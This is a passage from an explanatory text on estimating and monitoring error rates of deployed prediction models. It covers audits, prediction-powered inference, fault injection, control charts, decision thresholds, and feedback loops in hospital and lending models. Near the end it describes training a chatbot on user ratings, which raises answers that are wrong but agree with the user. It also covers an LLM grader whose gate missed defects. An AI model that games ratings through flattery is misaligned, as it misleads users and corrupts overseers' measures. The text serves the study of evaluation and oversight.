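The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate because wrong matches are rare. False alarms make up 1.98 of the 2.38 percentage points in the alarm share, so the formula subtracts one small number from another only slightly larger. An error of half a point in the false alarm rate is larger than the 0.4 points that come from real mistakes. If 20% of the matches were wrong, the same error would change the estimate only from 20% to 21%.

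The denominator, D + S − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so it is zero for a signal that fires equally often on right and wrong predictions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². Halving J therefore doubles the width of the uncertainty interval.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate study, such a test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 people without HIV. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.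 About 80% of the variance comes from estimating the test's specificity from only 32 people without HIV, so testing thousands more survey participants would do little to narrow that range.

An early coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem with a much better test. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the test's specificity was about 99.5% but could have been anywhere from 98.8% to 99.8%. False positives alone could therefore have made up 0.2% to 1.2% of the tests. The survey's revised estimate of prevalence was 1.2% before adjusting for demographics and 2.8% afterwards. One reanalysis gave estimates of 0.27% and 3.21%, and another gave a range from 0% to 2.1%.

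Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the formula often gives negative estimates and treats the test's error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen also gave a variance formula for rates estimated from a sample, which avoids the second problem. Another solution is to repeat the calculation with randomly redrawn inputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this 10,000 times for a classifier that decides whether items from two reviews are similar. It redraws the papers and the classifier's two rates each time, then takes the interval from the spread of the results.

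Such intervals don't account for the risk that the rates have changed. The same paper measured the classifier's rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Some of these were pairs of human reviewers, a type missing from the labelled set. The paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

Suppose the parcel company installs a better model that halves the error rate to 0.5%. In the same month, a new customer who declares weights carelessly raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 2.5%. The alarm share rises to 2.69%, and the formula, still using the old rates, gives an error rate of 1.8%. The company would conclude that the new model makes almost twice as many mistakes as the old one.

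Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. When one language model graded biology answers from two others, the grader's J was 0.09 for the first and 0.38 for the second. Using the same error rates for both models could give a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on a corrected comparison, which requires some of the labelling that shared rates were meant to avoid.

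### Auditing a random sample

The simplest way to obtain the two rates is an audit sample. The company picks 2,000 parcels at random, whether or not they triggered an alarm, and a clerk reads each label. With the rates above, a typical result would be:

| Measure | Count in the audit | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20 of 2,000 | 1.0% | 0.7% to 1.5% |
| Detection rate | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
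| False alarm rate | 40 of 1,980 | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.7% |

The audit measures the false alarm rate fairly precisely, but the detection rate depends on only 20 errors. Even the false alarm rate isn't precise enough for the Rogan–Gladen formula. With the rates from this audit, the corrected error rate would be 1% plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. Counting the errors in the audit gives 1% plus or minus about 0.4 points. The company would need rates from an audit of more than 40,000 parcels to match that precision with the formula. The formula is therefore most useful when a large audit already exists and the company has good reason to think the rates still apply.

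Checking alarms and silent cases separately makes better use of the clerk's time. Suppose the clerk checks 500 of the 2,380 alarms and 1,500 of the 97,620 silent cases, and finds 84 errors in the first group and 9 in the second. The company has to scale up each group before adding them:

- 84/500 × 2,380 = about 400 errors with an alarm
- 9/1,500 × 97,620 = about 586 errors without one

That gives about 986 errors and a detection rate of 41%, probably between 27% and 56%. Dividing the 93 errors found by the 2,000 parcels checked would give an error rate of 4.7%, which is almost five times too high because the clerk deliberately checked alarms at a higher rate than other parcels.

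If an audit finds no errors among n silent cases, the true error rate among silent cases could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, if an audit finds no errors in 300 cases, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 missed errors among the 97,620 silent parcels.

Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021), in *MLDEMON*, argue that auditing only when something looks unusual, to save money, can miss a decline in accuracy that isn't visible in the model's inputs. Their method never stops auditing completely, but it requests labels more often when the inputs' latest anomaly score ranks high among all earlier scores. A minimum rate limits how long a hidden decline can last, and a maximum rate limits the cost.

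The researchers tested this method on eight data streams, including spam emails, weather records and photographs of faces in which more and more people wore masks. Overall, it gave more accurate estimates for the same number of labels than either a fixed schedule or auditing only after an alarm. Auditing only after an alarm often beat the fixed schedule, but sometimes did much worse. The guarantee behind the minimum rate assumes gradual change, so a sudden fault between two audits could go unnoticed for a while.

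### Combining a small audit with many cheap signals

The audit covers only 2,000 parcels, whereas the scale covers all 100,000. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a model. It starts with the average of the cheap values and uses the reliable ones to correct its bias. For the parcels, the scale's alarms are the cheap values:

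error rate = alarm share among all parcels − (alarm share in the audit − error share in the audit).

The audit had 48 alarms (2.4%) and 20 errors (1.0%), so the alarms overstated the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. Among all parcels, 2.38% had alarms, so the estimated error rate is 2.38 − 1.4 = 0.98%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method doesn't divide by J, and it needs no rates from another time or place.

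The uncertainty depends on how often the signal disagrees with the truth. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(v/n + w/N),

where v is the variance of the difference between signal and truth in the audit of n parcels, and w is the variance of the signal among all N parcels. Here the audit contained 40 false alarms and 12 misses, so v is about 0.026, and the interval is ±0.7 percentage points. The audit alone gave ±0.4. Adding the scale's data has made the estimate worse.

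When errors are rare, the method helps only if the signal makes fewer mistakes than the model it checks. In the audit, the scale made 52 mistakes and the model made 20. If the scale had a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would make about four mistakes, and the interval would shrink to ±0.2 points. Without the scale, the company would need to audit four or five times as many parcels to get the same precision.

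A later version, PPI++, limits the damage from a poor signal. In Fiedler's notation, the estimate is the error share in the audit plus λ × (alarm share in the full data − alarm share in the audit). The weight λ is close to 1 for an excellent signal and close to 0 for a useless one. For the original scale, the best weight is about 0.16, and the interval is only slightly narrower than with the audit alone. A weak signal is therefore unlikely to replace many labels, even if the company has millions of readings.

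### Planting errors to test the monitor

An audit of a reliable model finds too few errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. The company can create as many errors as it needs through fault injection, which Buerkle and colleagues used to test their lidar monitor. Staff could assign the wrong record to 200 marked test parcels, count the alarms, and remove the parcels before they reach a truck.

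The result depends on which errors they plant. Suppose 100 parcels get a random record, and the scale detects 90 of them because the weights are usually very different. The other 100 get the record of another parcel from the same sender, and the scale detects only 30 because the goods are similar. The detection rate is 60% overall. But if five out of six genuine mistakes involve two parcels from the same sender, the scale will detect only 40% of genuine mistakes:

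1/6 × 90% + 5/6 × 30% = 40%.

The company should therefore report a detection rate for each type of planted error and use an audit to learn how common each type is. It needs correctly matched parcels, rather than planted errors, to measure the false alarm rate.

Fault injection can also test everything between the signal and the response. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. A language model graded its test conversations, and an automatic gate passed every conversation in one batch of 100, but a human reviewer found 23 different defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct such a result, because when there are no alarms it returns zero or a negative number whatever the true error rate.

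The grader did notice defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and most of these notes concerned the contents of the shopping cart or the customer's confirmation of an order. But its scoring form had no category for such problems, so nearly all of them counted as faults in "brand voice". The gate also didn't use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Someone could have discovered this quickly by planting a wrong order and checking whether the gate failed the conversation.

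Software engineers already run tests like this, which they call *chaos engineering*. They deliberately disrupt a running system, for instance by shutting down a server, to see whether the rest keeps working. Kästner suggests doing the same with models, for example by releasing an outdated model to see whether anyone notices. He recommends limiting the tests to a few users and making the tests easy to stop, because a planted fault can cause real harm.

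### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two imperfect checkers can help estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists count animals with a similar method, called *capture and recapture*. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the company runs the scale on a batch of parcels without diverting any of them, and drivers report parcels that don't belong on their route. After a clerk has removed the false alarms, the scale has found 60 errors and the drivers have found 50, with 30 in common. The drivers found 30 of the scale's 60 errors, so they seem to find half of all errors. If so, their 50 errors are half of the total:

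total = 60 × 50/30 = 100.

Together, the two checkers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, which leaves 20 that neither found.

This calculation requires that the drivers are as likely to find an error that the scale missed as one that it found. That is often untrue. If the model confuses two parcels from the same sender to neighbouring streets, the weights may match and the driver may not notice the wrong address. Errors that are easy for one checker are then easy for the other, and the overlap is too large. The table assumes that there are really 100 errors and changes only the overlap:

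| Errors found by both | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 150 | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 30 |

In the last row, the company would think it had found almost everything when it had missed 30% of the errors. Another 100 errors that neither checker can detect would leave all three counts unchanged. When the checkers tend to miss the same things, for example because of a common cause, the estimated total is best read as a minimum. The opposite problem occurs if the company diverts the parcels that the scale flags. The drivers never see those parcels, so the overlap drops towards zero and the estimated total becomes far too large.

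The same reasoning applies to human reviewers, whose judgement an audit treats as the truth. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two annotators read 80 conversations independently. One marked 15 as defective and the other 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives 15 × 9/8, or about 17 defective conversations, compared with the 16 that at least one of them marked. But both annotators read the same transcripts with the same instructions, so they may have overlooked the same subtle defects. The second annotator marked only 60% as many conversations as the first, so an audit by a single person can seriously underestimate the error rate.

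### Detecting a trend

Alarms can give reason to check the model as well as individual parcels. If the number of alarms rises, the model is worth checking even if nobody knows which parcels are wrong. An alarm triggered by such a rise can be reliable even when five out of six individual alarms are false, because it combines thousands of signals.

Suppose the company handles 10,000 parcels a day. It expects 238 alarms, and if parcels are independent, the standard deviation is

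√(10,000 × 0.0238 × 0.9762) = about 15.

A *control chart* plots the daily count and raises an alarm if the count goes above a fixed limit, often three standard deviations over the average. Here the limit is 284, and a false alarm occurs about once every two years. If the model's error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the average count increases to 257, which is still below the limit. The chart then has about a 4% chance of raising an alarm on any one day, so it takes about three weeks on average to detect the change.

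A *cumulative-sum test* detects small, lasting changes sooner by adding up the excess from each day. The company first subtracts a reference value halfway between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 248. It adds each day's difference to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, say 60:

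| Day | Alarms | Alarms minus 248 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 262 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 255 | 7 | 23 |
| 4 | 268 | 20 | 43 |
| 5 | 249 | 1 | 44 |
| 6 | 261 | 13 | 57 |
| 7 | 258 | 10 | 67 |

None of these days would have triggered the control chart, but the cumulative sum passes 60 on day 7. On average, the cumulative sum detects this change in about a week, and its false alarms are about as rare as the chart's. The control chart detects a sudden large rise just as quickly and is easier to explain, so companies can run both.

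Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes, because parcels from one careless sender tend to arrive together. The company should therefore set its limits from several weeks of its own data. It also needs to find out why the count rose, because an increase in the scale's false alarm rate from 2% to 2.2% would produce almost the same daily counts as the rise in model errors. The clerk could tell the two causes apart by auditing a few hundred recent alarms, since alarm precision would rise if the model were making more errors and fall if the scale were raising more false alarms. Precision would change by only a few percentage points, however, so the clerk may have to check more alarms than that.

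Watching too many trends produces so many alarms that teams stop paying attention to them. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, describe teams that test every input of a model for changes. With 1,000 inputs and a 5% false alarm rate, each round of tests gives about 50 false alarms. On very large datasets, the tests also flag real changes that are too small to matter.

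They suggest estimating the model's accuracy from the mix of cases instead. In their example, a model predicts whether New York taxi passengers will leave a large tip. It was right on 80% of training trips in the Financial District and 50% in Midtown. If it now handles 100 trips in the first area and 500 in the second, its expected accuracy is

(100 × 80% + 500 × 50%)/600 = 55%.

This calculation shows when a change in the mix of trips matters. It doesn't reveal a change within each area, such as passengers everywhere tipping less during a recession, because it still uses the old accuracy figures.

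A few true labels can fill this gap. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to a continuous stream of data. At each step, the monitor receives one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones, and a second model guesses the missing labels. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since the start and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal error rate plus a tolerance. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long it runs.

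In one experiment, a classifier received images with gradually increasing noise. Its true average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. With the true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 800, and a method without true labels raised no alarm. In a test with a question-answering model, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the additional labels and about step 530 with the true labels alone. The additional labels shortened the delay only modestly in both tests. These experiments allowed a false alarm chance of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would have lengthened all the delays.

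Averaging errors from the start makes the monitor slow to detect a change after a long period without problems. If a model is wrong on 1% of cases for 300 days and then on 2%, its average error rate reaches 1.5% only after another 300 days. A cumulative sum avoids this delay because it returns to zero while the model is working well.

### When an alarm justifies acting

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the prediction is wrong. C_miss is the loss from leaving a wrong prediction alone when intervening would have prevented it, and C_false is the cost of intervening when the prediction was right. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Intervening is better if

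p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which is the same as

p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss).

Suppose checking a parcel by hand costs $0.20 and sending it to the wrong city costs $10, fifty times as much. The threshold is 0.20/10.20, or about 2%. A parcel with an alarm has a 17% chance of being wrong, so a clerk should check it. A parcel without one has a 0.6% chance, so the company should let it pass. For 100,000 parcels, the costs are:

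| Policy | Unnecessary checks | Wrong parcels sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Check parcels with an alarm | 1,980 | 600 | $6,396 |
| Check everything | 99,000 | 0 | $19,800 |

Checking the alarms saves money even though most are false. There are about five false alarms for each real one, so checking would stop being worthwhile if a wrong parcel cost less than about five times as much as a check. If a wrong parcel cost more than about 160 times as much as a check, the parcels without an alarm would need checking too. The company would then be paying clerks to repeat all the model's work, and it should look for a better signal or stop using the model for those parcels.

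With a yes-or-no signal, the company can only act on all the alarms or none of them, but a signal with several levels lets it act on some and ignore the rest. Suppose 380 of the alarms involve a large difference in weight, and 260 of these are correct (68%). Of the other 2,000, 140 are correct (7%). If a wrong parcel costs three times as much as a check, the threshold is 25%, so the company should act only on the large differences.

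The rule also assumes that intervening works. If the clerk fails to correct half of the wrong matches, acting prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold rises from 2% to almost 4%. It can also be hard to estimate how bad a missed error or an unnecessary check is, especially when a miss could injure someone. But an engineer can still calculate the ratio between the two that a policy implies and judge whether it is reasonable. A hospital that ignores alarms with a precision of 17% is treating a missed error as less than five times as bad as an unnecessary check.

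### Acting in time

An alarm can prevent harm only if

detection time + response time < time to harm.

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres a second and needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, the car has 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, in which to detect the mistake and start braking. That is enough time for a monitor that takes 0.5 seconds and brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond. A remote operator who needs five seconds to understand the scene would be too slow, even with perfect judgement.

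The time limit therefore helps determine which response is possible:

| Response | Time available | What it requires | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe fallback | Seconds or less | An action that does little damage if the alarm is false | Divert the parcel to a side belt |
| Human review | Minutes to hours | A person who can see something the model missed | A clerk reads the label before the evening truck leaves |
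| Rollback | Hours to days | A working earlier version and evidence of a trend | Return to last month's model |

A fallback can also create time for a slower response. Suppose a parcel reaches its truck 30 seconds after the camera photographs the label. A clerk who takes a minute to read the label and correct the record would be too late. But if the scale takes two seconds and a mechanical arm needs three more to push the parcel onto the side belt, the clerk has until the evening. Stopping a car suddenly on a motorway is dangerous in itself, so the designer may have to choose a milder fallback, such as slowing down and increasing the distance to the car in front.

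Human review also depends on how many alarms people can handle. If each check takes three minutes, the 2,380 alarms take 119 hours to check, or about 18 minutes for each wrong match found. When alarms arrive faster than clerks can check them, the wait adds to the response time. The company can first check the alarms most likely to be correct, or those for parcels whose truck leaves soonest.

A rollback doesn't help parcels that have already left, but it can prevent more of the same mistakes. Kästner describes the *canary release* as a way to limit the damage before enough evidence is available. A company first gives a new version to its own staff and fewer than 1% of its users, then to 5%, 20% and finally everyone. If the new version performs worse than the old one at any stage, the system returns everyone to the old version. Kästner recommends automating this, because an engineer searching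 for the right commands during an emergency can easily make things worse.

The small early stages of a rollout limit harm to users but provide little evidence. Suppose the parcel company's new model is wrong on 3% of parcels instead of 1%. At 100 parcels a day, it makes two extra errors a day, and the scale's alarms rise only from about 2.4 to 3.1 a day, which is indistinguishable from chance. At 2,000 parcels a day, alarms rise from 48 to 63. A cumulative sum would detect that increase within a few days, but the model would also make 40 extra errors a day. An audit of the first few hundred parcels could reveal the problem sooner, since it would find about nine errors in 300 parcels instead of three.

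A rollback also works only if the new version caused the trouble. If a large customer redesigned its labels in the same week, last month's model may read them even worse. During a canary release, the company can check whether the new version is at fault by comparing the two versions on parcels from the same day, because both then receive the new labels.

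## When acting on predictions or training on the signal distorts it

In many settings, acting on a prediction changes the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the hospital's records look the same as after a false alarm. This problem grows as people act on more predictions. It doesn't arise when a clerk checks a parcel, because the check doesn't change whether the model's match was right. Training a model to improve a signal can also make the signal less reliable, increasingly so as training continues, because the model may learn to produce better readings without making fewer mistakes.

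### When treatment hides a correct prediction

Suppose a hospital model monitors 1,000 patients, 120 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. It flags 100 of these and no one else, so all its alarms are correct. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of them from deteriorating. Those 60 alarms look false in the hospital's records because the patients never deteriorated.

| | No treatment | Treatment saves 60 | Treatment saves 90 |
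|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Apparent alarm precision | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent detection rate | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |

The model makes the same predictions in all three columns, but it appears less accurate as the treatment becomes more effective. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors who respond with fluids and hydrocortisone may prevent the fall, then lose trust in the model because its warnings seem exaggerated. The researchers suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If they nearly always do, an apparent drop in accuracy may be a sign of success.

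The last row of the table stays the same because patients without an alarm get no extra treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that this holds whenever a model influences treatment only through its alarms. The hospital can therefore still notice if the model starts to miss more patients, but it needs other evidence to count false alarms.

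Retraining the model on these records can harm patients. The new version will predict a 40% risk of deterioration for patients like the flagged ones. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, they will stop treating this group, and all 100 will deteriorate. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a milder example. A patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. Repeated retraining might settle on a prediction of 30%, which leads to just enough treatment to keep the risk at 30%. The prediction is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% untreated risk would justify.

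### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre uses a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

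Invented numbers illustrate the effect on AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died (ties count as half).

| | Slow-growing tumours: survivors out of 100 | Fast-growing tumours: survivors out of 100 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

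Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting with two groups of patients. The hospital used to treat both groups or neither and now treats only one, so treatment has changed for only one group. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens, and whether that is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

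| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the example of the hospital that saved 60 patients in the last. The AUC of that hospital's model falls from 0.92 to 0.80 because the treatment works.

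They also prove a result about *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, either it hasn't changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. So stable calibration isn't evidence that the model is helping patients.

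Both results depend on the simplified setting, and real hospitals usually treat some patients in each group. In the researchers' simulations, however, some harmful models had a stable or rising AUC even with ordinary treatment effects. The researchers recommend the table only for judging past deployments, not for evaluating new models.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that decides who should receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital's cut-off is 10%, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Even if ECMO has become much safer for these patients in the meantime, the hospital's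 records can't show it.

### Cases whose outcome nobody sees

If a lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls it from his work for a small-loans company. The company could check whether a borrower had defaulted if an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but it had no repayment record for loans that an officer had refused and the model would have approved.

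Suppose loan officers approved 700 of 1,000 applications. A new model would approve 650 of these and 100 of the refused ones. Of the 650 borrowers, 52 defaulted. The default rate among the model's approvals would have been 7% if none of the other 100 had defaulted and 20% if all had. The officers may have refused those 100 for a good reason that isn't in the file, such as something an applicant said in an interview, so the company can't safely assume that they would have defaulted as often as the 650. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the data may support only a range of answers when the decision maker knows more than the records contain.

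Differences between decision makers can narrow this range. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduces a method called *contraction* that uses these differences. One of its examples is bail, where a court can't learn whether a detained defendant would have returned if released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge releases 800 of 1,000, and 72 of those 800 fail to return. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and the researchers remove the 100 it ranks riskiest. If 55 of the remaining 800 failed to return, the model would have done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

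This comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, for example because the court assigns cases at random. It also provides no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as a general limit of statistical corrections, which usually assume that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. People may always refuse certain kinds of cases, and the outcomes of those cases then never appear in the data.

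A randomised trial can compare two ways of deciding even though many outcomes stay hidden. D’Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some officers see a model's advice and others don't. Suppose each group handles 1,000 randomly assigned applications, and T of the applicants in each group would default if they got a loan:

| | Officers alone | Officers with the model's advice |
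|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 700 | 720 |
| Borrowers who default | 70 | 60 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | T − 70 | T − 60 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 370 − T | 340 − T |

Nobody knows T, but it cancels out when the company subtracts one column from the other. With the model's advice, officers refuse ten more applicants who would have defaulted and 30 fewer who would have repaid. The method assumes that who decides, and how, doesn't affect whether someone given a loan would repay it. For a model that decides alone, the method gives only a range, because the model would approve some loans that no officer in the trial would have made. Combining data from both groups gives a narrower range than using either group alone.

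### Withholding predictions from a random group

The most direct remedy for both hidden and self-fulfilling predictions is a *holdout set*, a random group of cases that people handle as they would without the model. If the hospital calculates alarms for some patients but doesn't show them to doctors, it can check those alarms against what happens to the patients. In the earlier example, hiding 50 alarms would let about 30 patients deteriorate whom treatment would have saved, unless their doctors noticed the danger themselves. Even if all 50 patients deteriorated, the hospital would know only that the alarm precision is probably above 94%. A film service, by contrast, loses almost nothing by hiding its recommendations from 50 viewers. Ansari and colleagues point out that the ethical objection to withholding predictions becomes stronger once doctors rely on the model and its use is part of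 standard care.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout set, because without one everybody eventually gets worse predictions, while a holdout set limits the harm to a small group. Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors use a risk score to help decide who should take aspirin. The paper assumes that developers retrain the score every five years in a region with 400,000 pregnancies over that period. It estimates that the best holdout set would contain about 10,300 women (2.6%), whose doctors would follow ordinary guidelines instead. The paper's published rates imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among these women, out of about 8,200 cases in the region.

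The researchers used artificial data because they didn't have the score's original data, so the best size for the holdout set could be quite different in practice. They also found that the best size grows more slowly than the population. Under their simplest assumptions, a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large. A hospital can't replace the holdout set with patients who got a high score but happened to go untreated, because doctors may have had reasons not to treat them.

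Pausing the treatment for everyone would also give data unaffected by it, but Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that a hospital may have to send a whole team home or find other work for it. Statistical weighting is another option if treatment is partly a matter of chance. If doctors treat 80% of a certain kind of patient, each untreated patient of that kind can count five times. But many hospitals treat everyone above a fixed score, which leaves no untreated patients above it to weight.

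A hospital that has run a randomised trial of the treatment can check the model's predictions against the outcomes of patients who didn't receive it. Chen and colleagues also use the treated patients. They estimate each patient's probability of the outcome without treatment, and how much treatment changes it. They then weight the treated group so that it resembles an untreated one. In their tests, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated patients alone.

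Fixed cut-offs make it easier to measure how well a treatment works. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk above 15%, patients at 14.9% and 15.1% are nearly alike apart from the treatment, so comparing their outcomes shows its effect near the cut-off. The effect may be different for patients at 60%. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method, called *regression discontinuity*, to models that change over time.

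Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some hospitals or wards use the model and others don't. These trials show whether patients do better when doctors have the model, which matters more than its accuracy. But they are expensive and can take years, so the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

### How many cases does a test need?

An organisation may first want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing this before building a model. Each case gets a random yes-or-no prediction, people act on it, and the researchers compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs in a share a₀ of one group and a₁ of the other, the number of cases needed in each group, at a 5% false alarm rate, is

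N = 3.84 × (2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²)/(2(a₀ − a₁)²).

For shares of 50% and 40%, this gives 190 cases per group. For 50% and 48%, it gives about 4,800, because a difference one fifth as large needs about 25 times as many cases. Even these numbers are low, because they put the expected result exactly at the alarm limit, where the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

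The test also assumes that predictions have a similar effect on everyone. If acting on a prediction helps half of the people and harms the other half equally, the test's two groups have the same average outcome. A hospital also can't assign treatments at random when doctors already know who needs them, so the test is better suited to decisions where either choice is acceptable.

### Correcting the records for the treatment

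Holdout sets are hard to justify for models that predict death or readmission to hospital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect their own outcomes, describes several methods that use the altered data instead. Ansari and colleagues' correction is a recent example. It estimates what the alarm precision would have been if nobody had acted on the model:

corrected precision = observed precision − E/A,

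where A is the share of patients whom the model flags, and E is the change in the share of patients who deteriorate because doctors use the model. In the hospital example, the model flags 10% of patients, and its use prevents 60 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, so E is −0.06. The corrected precision is 0.40 + 0.06/0.10 = 100%, which is the true value. A similar formula raises the apparent detection rate from 67% to the true 83%.

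To estimate E, the hospital needs to know how many more patients doctors treat because of the model and how well the treatment works. If it believes treatment prevents 40% of deteriorations when the real figure is 60%, the corrected precision will be 80% instead of 100%. Simply comparing treated and untreated patients won't reveal the treatment's effect, because doctors treat the sickest patients first. The hospital has to adjust for every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and it can't test whether it has found them all.

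Ansari and colleagues tested the correction only in simulations. In one set, the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points. The relative error was then about 40% for the uncorrected detection rate and about 65% for the uncorrected precision, while the corrected values stayed close to the truth. This shows that the formulas work when the estimate of the treatment's effect is good, but a good estimate is harder to get in a hospital. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a monitor that updates its prediction every hour.

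A model can instead predict each patient's risk both with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer such models because they separate the effects of the patient's condition from the effects of what the doctor does. But these models also need either trial data or the same untestable assumption, and only one of the two predictions can be checked for a given patient.

### When the signal becomes the goal of training

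Implicit feedback and ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, so developers are tempted to train on them as well as measure with them. This may work well at first, because giving better answers is often the simplest way to get better ratings. But training rewards anything that raises ratings, including things unrelated to correctness.

Consider a chatbot that handles four kinds of exchange. The figures are invented:

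| Kind of answer | Users who approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and welcome | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct, but contradicts the user | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong, but agrees with the user | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Wrong in another way | 20% | 15% | 10% |

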